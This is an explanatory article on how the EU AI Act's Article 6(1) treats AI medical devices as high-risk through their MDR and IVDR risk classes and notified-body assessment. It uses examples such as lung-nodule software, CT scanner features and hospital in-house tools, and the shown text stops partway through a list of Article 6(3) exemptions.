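# How the EU AI Act classifies AI medical devices as high-risk under Article 6(1)

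## The two conditions in Article 6(1) and the device law they rely on

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages, the last of them in August 2028. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, limited-risk systems, and the large remainder, which pose little or no risk. Medical devices that contain AI, such as software that marks suspected tumours on a scan, already fall under one of two older laws. The Medical Devices Regulation (EU) 2017/745, or MDR, governs devices in general. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (EU) 2017/746, or IVDR, governs tests on samples from the body, such as blood or tissue. Whether such a device is also high-risk under the AI Act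 depends mostly on Article 6(1), which relies on how the MDR or IVDR treats the device.

Most of the Act's obligations apply to systems classified as high-risk. The provider, which is the company or body that develops the system and markets it under its own name, must manage risks throughout the system's life and train and test it on suitable data. It must also keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider needs a quality management system, and the product must pass a conformity assessment before sale. Providers of other systems have few obligations beyond the Act's prohibitions and, where relevant, its transparency rules, such as the requirement that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot.

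An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products, which *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) calls the product safety route. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A provider of an Annex III system can avoid the high-risk classification by documenting that the system poses no significant risk of harm, unless the system profiles people. Article 6(1) has no such exemption, so a manufacturer whose device meets its conditions cannot avoid the classification by arguing that the device is harmless.

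### The text of Article 6(1)

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets both of these conditions:

- (a) The AI system is itself a product under one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or its intended use is as a safety component of such a product.
- (b) That product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment under the Annex I law before it goes on the market or into service.

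A safety component is, roughly, a part that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. If the AI system is only a component, condition (b) applies to the product that contains it. For example, if a ventilator contains an AI system that warns of a blocked airway, condition (b) depends on whether the ventilator needs outside assessment. How the AI system is supplied makes no difference. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists software updates, add-ons and remote services among its examples.

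The high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the MDR (point 11) and the IVDR (point 12). For products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the duties apply only through the sector's own legislation. A pending proposal would move the MDR and IVDR to Section B.

The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The consolidated text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows conditions (a) and (b) unchanged, with three new paragraphs after them. Paragraphs 1a and 1b clarify what counts as a safety component. Paragraph 1c excludes products that need third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.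 This should make little difference to medical devices, which need third-party assessment mainly for the safety of patients and users.

### Risk classes and notified bodies

Whether a device meets condition (b) depends on its risk class under the MDR or IVDR, and neither condition adds medical criteria of its own.

The MDR has four classes. Class I holds the simplest devices, such as wheelchairs and stethoscopes. Classes IIa and IIb hold devices of medium and higher risk (a hearing aid is typically IIa, a ventilator IIb), and class III holds the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves. The IVDR runs from class A, which includes general laboratory instruments and specimen containers, through B and C to class D, which includes tests that screen donated blood for HIV. The manufacturer works out the class from the device's intended purpose and the rules in an annex to each regulation.

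For an ordinary class I or class A device, the manufacturer checks its own product against the law, draws up the technical documentation and declares that the device conforms. For a device in a higher class, the manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated and "notified" to the Commission. It is often a commercial testing and certification company. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and examines technical documentation, including the clinical evidence. If satisfied, it issues the certificate the manufacturer needs to sell the device in the EU, and it then carries out regular audits. The AI Act calls this third-party conformity assessment.

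Device law affects whether a device is high-risk under Article 6(1), but a high-risk label does not raise the device's MDR or IVDR class or require a notified body where device law does not. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the amended Article 43(3) that manufacturers need not choose third-party assessment solely because their product includes a high-risk AI system as a safety component. When a notified body must assess a high-risk device, it checks the AI Act's requirements as part of that assessment.

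### Why the notified body became the test

The legislator explained its choice in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. According to Recital 47, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, EU product law exists to ensure that only safe products reach the market, and digital components, including AI, can make a product dangerous. The recital adds that diagnostic and decision-support systems should be reliable and accurate because in health care "the stakes for life and health are particularly high". DATUREX's *Recital 50* states that AI in products such as medical devices and in vitro diagnostics is to count as high-risk if the product undergoes third-party assessment.

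The European Commission's draft guidelines give the fullest explanation of why the involvement of an outside assessor, called a notified body, is treated as a sign of risk. EU product laws draw on a common set of assessment procedures, modules A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer carries out the assessment alone, and the Commission's handbook on product rules reserves this module for simple products that pose little risk to the public. The more demanding procedures involve a notified body at the design stage, the production stage or both. Legislators are supposed to match the procedure to the product's risk, so when a law requires a notified body, they have already judged that the product needs closer scrutiny. The AI Act adopts that judgment. The Commission described the result as a targeted mechanism, meant to cover AI that affects the safety of regulated products and to spare low-risk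 products the burden.

A manufacturer must know its device's risk class anyway, so it can usually tell whether condition (b) is met without a second risk assessment.

A device's class is a rough measure of the risk from its AI system, because it reflects the danger of the whole device in its intended use. It does not directly measure the risk from unrepresentative training data or from a model whose performance drifts after an update. A fairly complex AI system in a class I device may stay outside Article 6(1), while a much simpler one falls inside because its device is in class IIa. The legislator accepted this imprecision so that authorities could apply the test using existing paperwork.

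Some Annex I laws, including those on toys and radio equipment, let a manufacturer avoid the notified body for certain products by applying harmonised standards, which are European technical standards with a recognised legal effect. The Commission's draft position is that such a product still meets condition (b), because the law subjects it to enhanced scrutiny either way and the manufacturer's choice of procedure cannot decide its risk category. This issue hardly affects medical devices, because the MDR and IVDR offer no comparable option. A manufacturer of a class IIa device needs a notified body however many standards it applies. An ordinary class I device needs neither a notified body nor compulsory standards, so it does not meet condition (b) even under the Commission's broad reading of "required".

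### MDCG 2025-6

The most specific guidance for medical devices is MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers on how the AI Act and device law interact. The European Commission's announcement, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), is dated 19 June 2025. The Medical Device Coordination Group, established by the MDR, and the Artificial Intelligence Board, established by the AI Act, both endorsed the document. Representatives of all member states sit on both bodies. The Commission chairs the Group, and a member state chairs the Board.

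The guidance by the MDCG (2025) and the AI Board states on its opening page that it is not legally binding. It is not a Commission document and cannot be treated as the Commission's official position, and the power to interpret EU law with binding effect belongs to the EU's Court of Justice alone. Its answers also do not affect any guidance the Commission adopts under the AI Act. Still, the members of both groups represent the states whose authorities will enforce the two sets of rules, and the document is addressed to notified bodies as well as manufacturers, so a manufacturer that departs from it should expect to have to explain why.

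The guidance uses the term MDAI, for medical device artificial intelligence, and defines it widely enough to include accessories and in vitro diagnostics. Software counts only if it is an AI system in the Act's sense, which means that it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The two groups then restated the conditions of Article 6(1) in terms of device law and applied them to eight categories:

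| Device category | Notified body involved? | Conditions of Article 6(1) fulfilled? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I (non-sterile, non-measuring, not a reusable surgical instrument) | No | No |
| MDR class I (sterile, measuring or reusable surgical) | Yes | Yes |
| MDR class IIa, IIb, III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A (non-sterile) | No | No |
| IVDR class A (sterile) | Yes | Yes |
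| IVDR class B, C, D | Yes | Yes |
| In-house device under Article 5(5) MDR/IVDR | No | No |

Annex XVI of the MDR covers products without a medical purpose that resemble medical devices, such as coloured contact lenses and dermal fillers. In-house devices are those that a hospital or other health institution makes and uses itself.

The table is easy to misread because its two answer columns match in every row. It covers only condition (b), so its high-risk answers apply only where condition (a) is also met. A class IIb device may contain an AI system that is neither a device in its own right nor a safety component, and that AI system is not high-risk under Article 6(1), regardless of the table's entry for class IIb. The MDCG and the AI Board stated both conditions just above the table and labelled the table non-exhaustive. In a separate answer, they explained that a product in the Annex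 XVI row is likewise high-risk only if it is or contains an AI system and fulfils the conditions of Article 6(1).

The involvement of a notified body can be only loosely related to the risk of the AI, as the row on sterile class A diagnostics shows. For these products the notified body mainly assesses sterility, as the consultancy I3CGlobal explains. Sterility has little to do with how well an algorithm performs, yet the table's answer is yes.

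The two groups promised to keep updating their answers, but they do not appear to have revised them yet. *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), from the consultancy OpenRegulatory, still listed the June 2025 version as current on 12 August 2026. That version predates the 2026 amendments and does not cover paragraphs 1a to 1c. The table should still hold, because it rests on condition (b) and on device classes that the amendments did not change.

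### The Commission's guidelines

Article 6(5) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have adopted a final version.

The draft is a good guide to the Commission's thinking, but parts of it are out of date. It quotes the pre-July 2026 definition of "safety component" and treats machinery law as part of Section A, although the legislator has since moved it to Section B. On other points, the legislator wrote the Commission's reading into the Act. For example, the draft suggested that risks to radio spectrum should not count towards a high-risk classification, and paragraph 1c now addresses this for third-party assessment. The draft sets out a method for all sectors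 and leaves room for more detailed guidance on particular ones, so even the final guidelines may not replace MDCG 2025-6.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. For AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), they start on 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027. For the uses listed in Annex III, they start on 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026.

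The European Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Notified bodies that already hold a designation under device law must apply for one under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

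A manufacturer that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the EU market before 2 August 2028 may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. These systems may include some devices sold to public hospitals.

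## Diagnostic software and built-in AI in devices that need a notified body

The MDCG and the AI Board say that most AI medical devices are in class IIa or higher under the MDR, or class B or higher under the IVDR, but they give no figures. All of these devices need a notified body and so meet condition (b) of Article 6(1). The AI system is high-risk if it also meets condition (a), which requires it to be a device itself or a safety component of one. This is easy to establish for diagnostic software sold on its own, but harder for a machine with several AI features, because some of them may be high-risk and others not.

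### Software that marks lung nodules

Lung nodules are small spots in the lung that show up on CT scans. Most are harmless, but some are early cancers. Suppose a company sells a program that marks possible nodules on chest scans for a radiologist to check.

The program must first be an AI system, which means it must infer from its input how to generate its output. A neural network trained on labelled scans clearly does this, but a simple tool that measures the distance between two points on an image probably does not.

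The program must also have a medical purpose. The MDR's definition of a medical device includes software that the manufacturer intends for diagnosis (the definition is reproduced in a classification form from IPEM, a British professional body for medical physics). Finding nodules is part of diagnosing lung disease. Whether the program runs on a phone, in the cloud or on another platform makes no difference, according to European Commission guidance on medical software. The MDR applies rather than the IVDR because the program works on images of the body, not samples taken from it.

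The program's class depends on Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR. The website Lexaris reproduces the part of the rule on diagnosis and treatment, and OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* summarises the rest:

| What the software is for | Class | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes |
| The same, where the decision may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb | Yes |
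| The same, where the decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III | Yes |
| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa | Yes |
| Monitoring vital parameters whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb | Yes |
| All other medical device software | I | Usually no |

The nodule program provides information for diagnosis, so it is at least class IIa. There is a good argument for a higher class, because a missed nodule could delay cancer treatment and a false alarm could lead to surgery on harmless tissue. The manufacturer has to justify its choice of class to the notified body, and the class affects how closely that body examines the product. The result under Article 6(1) is the same for classes IIa, IIb and III, because all three need a notified body.

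Rule 11 covers software that provides information people use to make decisions, so it applies even when a radiologist makes the final decision.

A similar product is already on the market. Imaging Technology News' *RevealDx Receives MDR Certification for RevealAI-Lung* (2025) describes software that scores how closely a nodule resembles a malignant one, to help radiologists recommend follow-up. RevealDx validated it on more than 1,500 patients.

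The nodule program is therefore high-risk. It satisfies condition (a) because it is itself a medical device, whether or not it is also a safety component, and it satisfies condition (b) because it needs a notified body.

The IVDR leads to the same result for AI that reads cancer slides. Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue on glass slides, and a scanner can turn these into digital images for software to search for cancer cells. Under the European Commission's decision steps for software, a program falls under the IVDR if it provides the kind of information that in vitro tests provide and uses only data from in vitro devices. The slide-reading software meets both conditions. The IVDR puts devices for screening, diagnosing or staging cancer in class C, so the software needs a notified body. Because it is also a device itself, it is high-risk.

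### A CT scanner with several AI features

The CT scanner that produces the lung images is a class IIb device, like other equipment that emits ionising radiation for diagnostic or therapeutic radiology. It needs a notified body, so condition (b) is met for every AI component inside it. The AI Act classifies AI systems, so this does not make the scanner as a whole high-risk, and the manufacturer must consider each AI feature separately.

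The scanner might have four such features. One schedules appointments, and another saves energy by putting parts of the machine on standby. A third monitors the patient table through a camera and sounds an alarm if an arm or a tube is about to get caught. The last performs image reconstruction, which turns the raw X-ray measurements into images and removes noise. If none of these is a device in its own right, each is high-risk only if it is a safety component.

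Under the amended Article 3(14), a component can be a safety component for either of two reasons:

- It fulfils a safety function, which means that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The European Parliament and Council added the explanation of "safety function" in July 2026. They considered the old definition too unclear for providers to apply and saw a risk that too many systems would count as high-risk. Two of the three paragraphs they added to Article 6 also concern safety components. Under paragraph 1a, an AI system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under paragraph 1b, such a system is still a safety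 component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

The provider has considerable control over whether a feature has a safety function, because it defines the intended purpose in its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. It has less control over the consequences of failure, which depend on how the product works. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the key evidence for those consequences is the system's architecture and an analysis of its possible failures. The draft predates the July amendments, but its examples remain useful because it explains "safety function" in almost the same words as the new definition. None of the examples is a medical device, so they can be applied to a scanner only by analogy.

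A scheduling tool that fills gaps in the appointment book serves efficiency. If it fails, patients wait longer or the scanner goes unused. The Commission's draft does not count inconvenience or a minor loss of service as endangerment, so paragraph 1a should exclude the tool. It might not be excluded if it also decides which patients are urgent, because an error could then delay an emergency scan.

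The draft gives two examples similar to the energy-saving feature. An AI system that plans a home's heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, because a failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill. An AI system that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently also saves energy, but it may be a safety component if a failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. By the same reasoning, Article 6(1) does not cover a feature that dims the scanner's displays overnight, but it probably covers one that could cut power during a scan-guided procedure.

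The alarm's purpose is to prevent injury, so it fulfils a safety function and is high-risk. The draft gives detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as an example of a safety function. The purpose is enough, so the manufacturer does not need to show that a failure is likely or what it would cause.

**Image reconstruction** is the hardest of the four. The manufacturer may say the feature produces clearer images, which sounds like performance optimisation under paragraph 1a. But software that removes noise could also remove a small lesion, and the radiologist would then be unable to report it. The Commission's draft counts incorrect outputs, including false negatives, as failures and illness as harm to health. On this reading, the feature is a safety component under paragraph 1b.

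A manufacturer would have a weak case for arguing that a diagnostic scanner that misses a disease harms the patient only indirectly, because the disease causes the injury. Doctors rely on the scanner's images when they decide whom to treat, and Rule 11 treats the consequences of a wrong diagnostic decision as a risk of the software. The draft does not discuss this situation, though, and most of its examples involve direct physical harm, such as a lift door closing on someone. The manufacturer could also argue that the draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure.

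AI reconstruction can produce usable images from less radiation, and manufacturers may advertise it for that reason. If that advertising makes reducing the patient's exposure part of the intended purpose, the feature arguably has a safety function, and paragraph 1a does not apply.

The same scanner can therefore contain two high-risk AI systems, the alarm and the image reconstruction, and two that are not high-risk. The manufacturer needs to document where each system begins and ends. If one model handles both scheduling and urgent cases, the manufacturer cannot rely on paragraph 1a for that model, because the paragraph covers only systems used solely for non-safety purposes.

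### When built-in AI is a device in its own right

Suppose the scanner's manufacturer installs the lung nodule program on the machine before delivery. Whether the program is a component of the scanner or a separate device affects how Article 6(1) applies.

Under the European Commission's draft, an AI system is a product itself if the provider places it on the market independently, it has its own intended purpose, and one of the Annex I laws regulates it directly. An AI system embedded in another product can still meet these criteria. The nodule program meets them if its developer also sells it separately for use with other scanners. It is then a device in its own right, and whether it meets condition (b) depends on its own class under Rule 11.

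If the nodule finder exists only as a function of this scanner, it is a component. Condition (b) then depends on the scanner's class, and the manufacturer must determine whether the function is a safety component. It probably is, because a failure could mean a missed cancer. The classification here is therefore the same whether the nodule finder is a component or a separate device. In other cases, a component can avoid a high-risk classification if it has no bearing on safety, but a separate device that needs a notified body cannot.

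The draft is less clear about AI that is sold separately but works as part of another product. Under the draft, such a system can still be a safety component, in which case the provider should evaluate it as part of the whole product's safety assessment. Software sold separately is therefore a device in its own right only if it also has its own intended purpose that falls under device law.

Device law makes a similar distinction when it assigns risk classes. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, explains that software that drives a device or influences its use generally takes that device's class, while independent software is classified separately. Software that controls the scanner's X-ray dose would therefore be class IIb, like the scanner. The nodule program, which analyses finished images, would be classified under Rule 11.

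### Why a medium-risk device can be high-risk under the AI Act

The nodule program may be in class IIa, which is medium risk under device law, and still be a high-risk AI system. Classification under device law affects classification under the AI Act, but not the reverse, as the MDCG and the AI Board confirmed in their answer to question 4 of MDCG 2025-6. The program therefore stays in class IIa, with the assessment procedure for that class.

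Before issuing a certificate for class IIa or class B devices, a notified body examines the technical documentation of at least one representative device from each category, rather than every device. For class IIb and class C devices, it examines at least one from each generic device group, which is narrower than a category. The two groups confirmed that these sampling rules also apply to high-risk AI devices.

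Under Recital 51 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system does not necessarily make the product high-risk under the law for that product. The recital gives the MDR and IVDR as particular examples because they require third-party assessment for medium-risk products as well as high-risk ones. The European Commission also concluded in its draft that the AI Act builds on the risk classes in product law and does not change them. The AI Act uses "high-risk" as a legal category for deciding which duties apply, so the label does not mean that a device is as dangerous as a pacemaker.

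Recital 51 resolves the apparent contradiction, but it does not show that the duties are proportionate. The Commission described Article 6(1) as a targeted rule that covers only a subset of regulated products. In medicine, that subset includes most devices with AI, if the MDCG and the AI Board are right about which classes these devices fall into. A class IIa program that helps measure a healing wound must meet the same set of AI requirements as a class III program whose errors could kill, although the provider can adapt its compliance measures to the risk.

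One argument for treating them alike is that a device's class does not reflect every risk from AI. The MDCG and the AI Board pointed out that the MDR and IVDR cover software risks but do not explicitly address those specific to AI. The argument against is that device law already requires representative clinical data and risk management throughout a device's life, so some of the AI Act's duties may duplicate existing work.

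In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council responded to the concern about duplication without changing the classification. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. A class IIa device would remain high-risk, but its manufacturer might have fewer additional duties.

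### One combined assessment

Under Article 43(3), the notified body covers both device law and the AI Act in a single assessment. For the nodule program, it would examine the clinical evidence as before, and also check AI Act requirements, including those on training data, automatic logging and human oversight. It would assess the quality management system against both laws. The manufacturer can add the elements the AI Act requires to its existing quality system and keep a single set of technical documentation.

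The same procedure applies if a device is also listed in Annex III, as emergency triage software is. This software helps decide which patients need care first. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that triage tools qualifying as medical devices must comply with both the MDR and the AI Act. The MDCG and the AI Board had already concluded that the device-law procedure should take precedence in such cases, and the July 2026 amendments added this rule to Article 43(3).

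The notified body must also be entitled to carry out the AI part of the assessment. A body designated under the MDR or IVDR can do so for now if that designation included a check of certain AI Act requirements on independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices.

That date is a deadline for applying, so some bodies may still be waiting for a decision when the rules take effect. According to recital 18 of the amending regulation, existing bodies should have the power to assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which suggests that the power ends in January 2028. Article 43(3) contains no end date. Because a recital cannot override an article, a body that has applied on time can probably continue, but a manufacturer planning an assessment for 2028 should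 ask about its notified body's status.

It should also ask which AI codes the notified body's designation covers, because a body competent to assess scanners may not have applied for every code its clients need. The new Annex XIV lists these codes, which describe the kinds of AI a body may assess. For the nodule program, the relevant codes are AIP 0111, for AI systems under the MDR, and AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video.

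To reduce paperwork, the AI Act allows a single application and a unified assessment for designation under both the Act and the device law, but only where the device law also provides for them. A body designated under several Section A laws, such as the MDR and the IVDR, needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

### Models already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts systems placed on the market before 2 August 2028 from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly. MDCG 2025-6, which the MDCG and the AI Board published in June 2025, follows the usual approach in EU product law and applies "placed on the market" to each individual product. Under this approach, a scanner sold before the deadline would be exempt, but an identical scanner sold afterwards would not. Recital 39 of the 2026 amending regulation instead applies the term to the type and model. If the manufacturer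 lawfully sold the first scanner of a model in the EU in 2027, it can still sell new units of that model in 2029 without further certification under the AI Act. This part of MDCG 2025-6 is therefore out of date, as are its references to 2 August 2027 as the starting date.

The exemption is more useful for stable hardware than for software that changes often. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates a significant design change with a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Extending the nodule program to other lung diseases would count because it changes the intended purpose, while correcting a spelling mistake in the program's menu would not. Whether retraining the model on new scans counts may depend on how much its performance changes.

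According to the MDCG and the AI Board, changes to a high-risk device that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the manufacturer specified them in its technical documentation and the notified body checked them during the initial assessment. It is unclear whether this helps a model that relies on Article 111(2), because such a model has never had an initial assessment under the AI Act.

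The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to leave older models unchanged. A company might postpone a useful improvement to its nodule program because the new version would need a full assessment under the AI Act. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

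## Class I devices and devices that hospitals make for themselves

Most AI medical devices that reach patients without a notified body examining them fall outside Article 6(1). The simplest case is ordinary class I software, which the manufacturer certifies alone.

### Ordinary class I devices

Little software qualifies for class I, because Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The 2019 edition of the MDCG's software guidance, MDCG 2019-11, gives the class I example of an app that helps a woman conceive. She enters her body temperature and the dates of her periods, and a statistical algorithm estimates whether she is fertile that day. The MDCG revised the guidance in June 2025, so a manufacturer should check the current text before relying on this example.

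A version of the app that learned patterns from users' data would probably be an AI system. It would meet condition (a), because it is itself a medical device, but not condition (b), because its manufacturer needs no notified body, so it would not be high-risk under Article 6(1). If the company marketed the same app for contraception, it would be high-risk, because Rule 15 of the MDR puts contraceptive devices in class IIb or higher and the manufacturer would then need a notified body.

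Suppose a class I powered wheelchair has an AI system that detects obstacles and applies the brakes. The AI system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury, but it is not high-risk under Article 6(1) because the wheelchair does not have to be assessed by a notified body.

The table in MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (MDCG 2025-6, 2025) lists ordinary class I devices as not high-risk. Osborne Clarke disagreed about class I software in June 2026, writing that self-certification "cannot be used to argue out of high-risk AI status". It reasoned that neither the MDR nor the IVDR requires manufacturers to apply harmonised standards in order to self-certify. That reason supports the opposite conclusion, because the European Commission proposed to treat self-assessment like third-party assessment only where such standards are compulsory.

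### Sterile, measuring and reusable surgical devices

Some class I devices need a notified body for one aspect only. Article 52(7) of the MDR limits its role to:

- sterility, if the manufacturer sells the device in sterile condition;
- accuracy of measurement, if the device has a measuring function;
- reuse, including cleaning, sterilisation and functional testing, if the device is a reusable surgical instrument.

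The table in MDCG 2025-6 has a "Yes" for sterile devices, measuring devices and surgical instruments. The "Yes" for surgical instruments is largely theoretical, because the MDR defines them as instruments that work without a connection to an active device and treats software as an active device. Sterile and measuring devices are more likely to contain AI.

Suppose a company makes a class I surgical lamp with an AI system that keeps the beam on the wound. The system is arguably a safety component, because a failure could leave the surgeon without light during an operation. The AI system is not high-risk if the company sells the lamp non-sterile, but it is if the lamp comes in sterile packaging, even though the notified body then examines only sterility.

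The argument for this reading is based on the wording of condition (b), which requires the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment but does not require the assessor to examine the AI. The sterile lamp must undergo such an assessment. The European Commission also accepted partial assessments in its draft guidelines. It counted modules A1 and A2 as procedures that need an outside or accredited in-house body, even though that body takes part only in the production phase and never reviews the design.

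The argument against classifying the lamp as high-risk is that Article 6(1) is meant to cover riskier products. The lamp needs assessment by a notified body only because poor sterilisation could cause an infection, and the legislator left it in the lowest risk class. No independent body examines its AI under device law.

The argument from the wording is stronger than the argument from the purpose, because a court that followed the purpose would have to read an extra condition into Article 6(1). The European Parliament and Council could have added that condition in July 2026, when they narrowed condition (b) in another way.

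It is also unclear whether high-risk classification would require an independent check of the AI. Under the amended Article 43(3), the AI Act's requirements become part of the device-law assessment, which suggests that the notified body must examine them. But the same article also requires the manufacturer to follow the device-law procedure, which for the lamp limits the notified body's review to sterility. On this reading, the manufacturer would have to meet the high-risk requirements but would check its own compliance.

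### What paragraph 1c changes

Paragraph 1c excludes only products that need third-party assessment "solely due to risks other than risks to health and safety", such as radio interference. Infection is a risk to health, so the exclusion does not cover the sterile lamp, even though the lamp's AI has nothing to do with that risk.

Measuring devices are less straightforward. Take a class I patient scale with an AI system that corrects the reading when the patient moves. The scale probably falls within condition (b), because the MDR's requirements on measurement are part of its general safety and performance requirements. Doctors also calculate some drug doses from body weight, so a false reading could harm a patient. The manufacturer could argue that the notified body checks only whether the scale is accurate, which is a technical matter like radio interference. The word "solely" makes this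 argument harder to defend, because one risk to health is enough to keep the scale within condition (b).

No EU authority appears to have answered this question. MDCG 2025-6 and the Commission's draft guidelines predate paragraph 1c, and the recitals of the amending regulation do not discuss measuring devices. Until one does, a manufacturer would be safer following the table.

The IVDR treats class A diagnostics similarly. A non-sterile laboratory instrument that uses AI to sort sample tubes needs no notified body and is outside Article 6(1). If a class A product is sterile, a notified body checks its sterility, and the answer in the table changes to "Yes". Paragraph 1c is unlikely to alter that, because contamination can affect health. This should affect few products, since a typical sterile class A product is a specimen container with no software.

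### A hospital's own cancer-detection tool

If a hospital's radiology department trains its own program to mark lung nodules on CT scans, the program is not high-risk under Article 6(1). If a company sold an identical program, a notified body would have to assess it, and it would be high-risk.

Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts a health institution from most of the regulation, including assessment by a notified body, for devices that it both makes and uses. Device law still treats such a device as put into service, so the AI Act can still apply to a hospital's own AI program even if nobody sells it. But the program fails condition (b) of Article 6(1) because no third party has to assess it, whatever risk class it would otherwise have.

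To rely on Article 5(5), the hospital must meet several conditions:

- The device must satisfy the relevant general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR. The hospital must publish a declaration to this effect and justify any requirement it does not fully meet.
- The hospital must make and use the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It must document why no equivalent device on the market can meet the specific needs of its patients, or meet them at the appropriate level of performance.
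- It must keep documentation on the device's design, manufacture and performance, and give its national authority information on request.
- It must review experience from clinical use and correct any problems.
- It must not transfer the device to another legal entity or manufacture it on an industrial scale.

Under the IVDR, the laboratory must also comply with the standard EN ISO 15189 or, where applicable, national rules.

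The condition on equivalent devices may be the hardest for a cancer-detection tool to meet, because companies already sell similar software. Saving the licence fee is not a patient need, so the hospital would have to show, for example, that the commercial products perform poorly on its patients. Under the ban on transfers, the hospital also loses the exemption if it gives the program to a hospital that is a separate legal entity, even free of charge. The program would then need assessment by a notified body and would become high-risk.

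These conditions provide some protection but do not match the AI Act's high-risk duties. The hospital must show that its program is safe and performs well, but the MDR has no specific rules on matters such as bias in training data or automatic logging. A missed tumour poses the same risk to a patient whoever wrote the software. The argument for treating the hospital differently is that its tool reaches fewer people and its own clinicians can watch how it performs.

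A hospital's position is less certain if it adapts a commercial product. Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk, as the European Commission explained in the general part of its draft. Whether a retrained nodule program remains high-risk depends on whether the hospital's version qualifies as an in-house device.

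### Emergency triage under Annex III

A device outside Article 6(1) can still be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its use is listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) of the annex covers emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission explained in its draft that errors in these systems can affect people in situations critical to life and health.

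The draft's examples of systems covered by point 5(d) include one that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment, and a chatbot that judges how urgently someone in a mental health crisis needs help. Point 5(d) does not cover software that schedules appointments, estimates healing times for bed management or transcribes emergency calls.

Triage software is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. Where Article 6(1) does not apply, the Commission's draft places triage software under Article 6(2). That should include in-house devices, so a triage tool that a hospital makes for itself is high-risk even though an in-house cancer detector may not be.

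Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot avoid this result with a disclaimer alone. For example, ruling out triage in the terms of service is not enough if the provider promotes its general-purpose medical chatbot for use in emergency departments.

### Biometric categorisation under Annex III

Point 1(b) of Annex III covers AI systems that use biometric data to infer a sensitive characteristic, such as health, and sort people by it. The European Commission gave the medical example of a system that records how patients walk, infers whether they have a disease that affects movement, and sorts them into early and advanced stages.

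This reading could cover a lot of medical AI. The AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require the data to identify anyone, and the Commission's list of biometric attributes includes heartbeats, eye movements, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and recordings of brain activity. Osborne Clarke advised companies to consider point 1(b) for tools that use biometric data to monitor Parkinson's disease or detect dementia.

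The Commission's list does not mention CT scans or tissue slides, but the Commission gives no clear reason why an ECG should count and a scan should not. If medical scans also counted, the hospital's cancer detector could be high-risk under Annex III, and the exclusion of in-house devices from Article 6(1) would matter much less. The final guidelines would be more useful if they made clear whether scans count.

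### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt an Annex III system under Article 6(3) if the system only:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a completed human activity;
- detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- prepares for an assessment.

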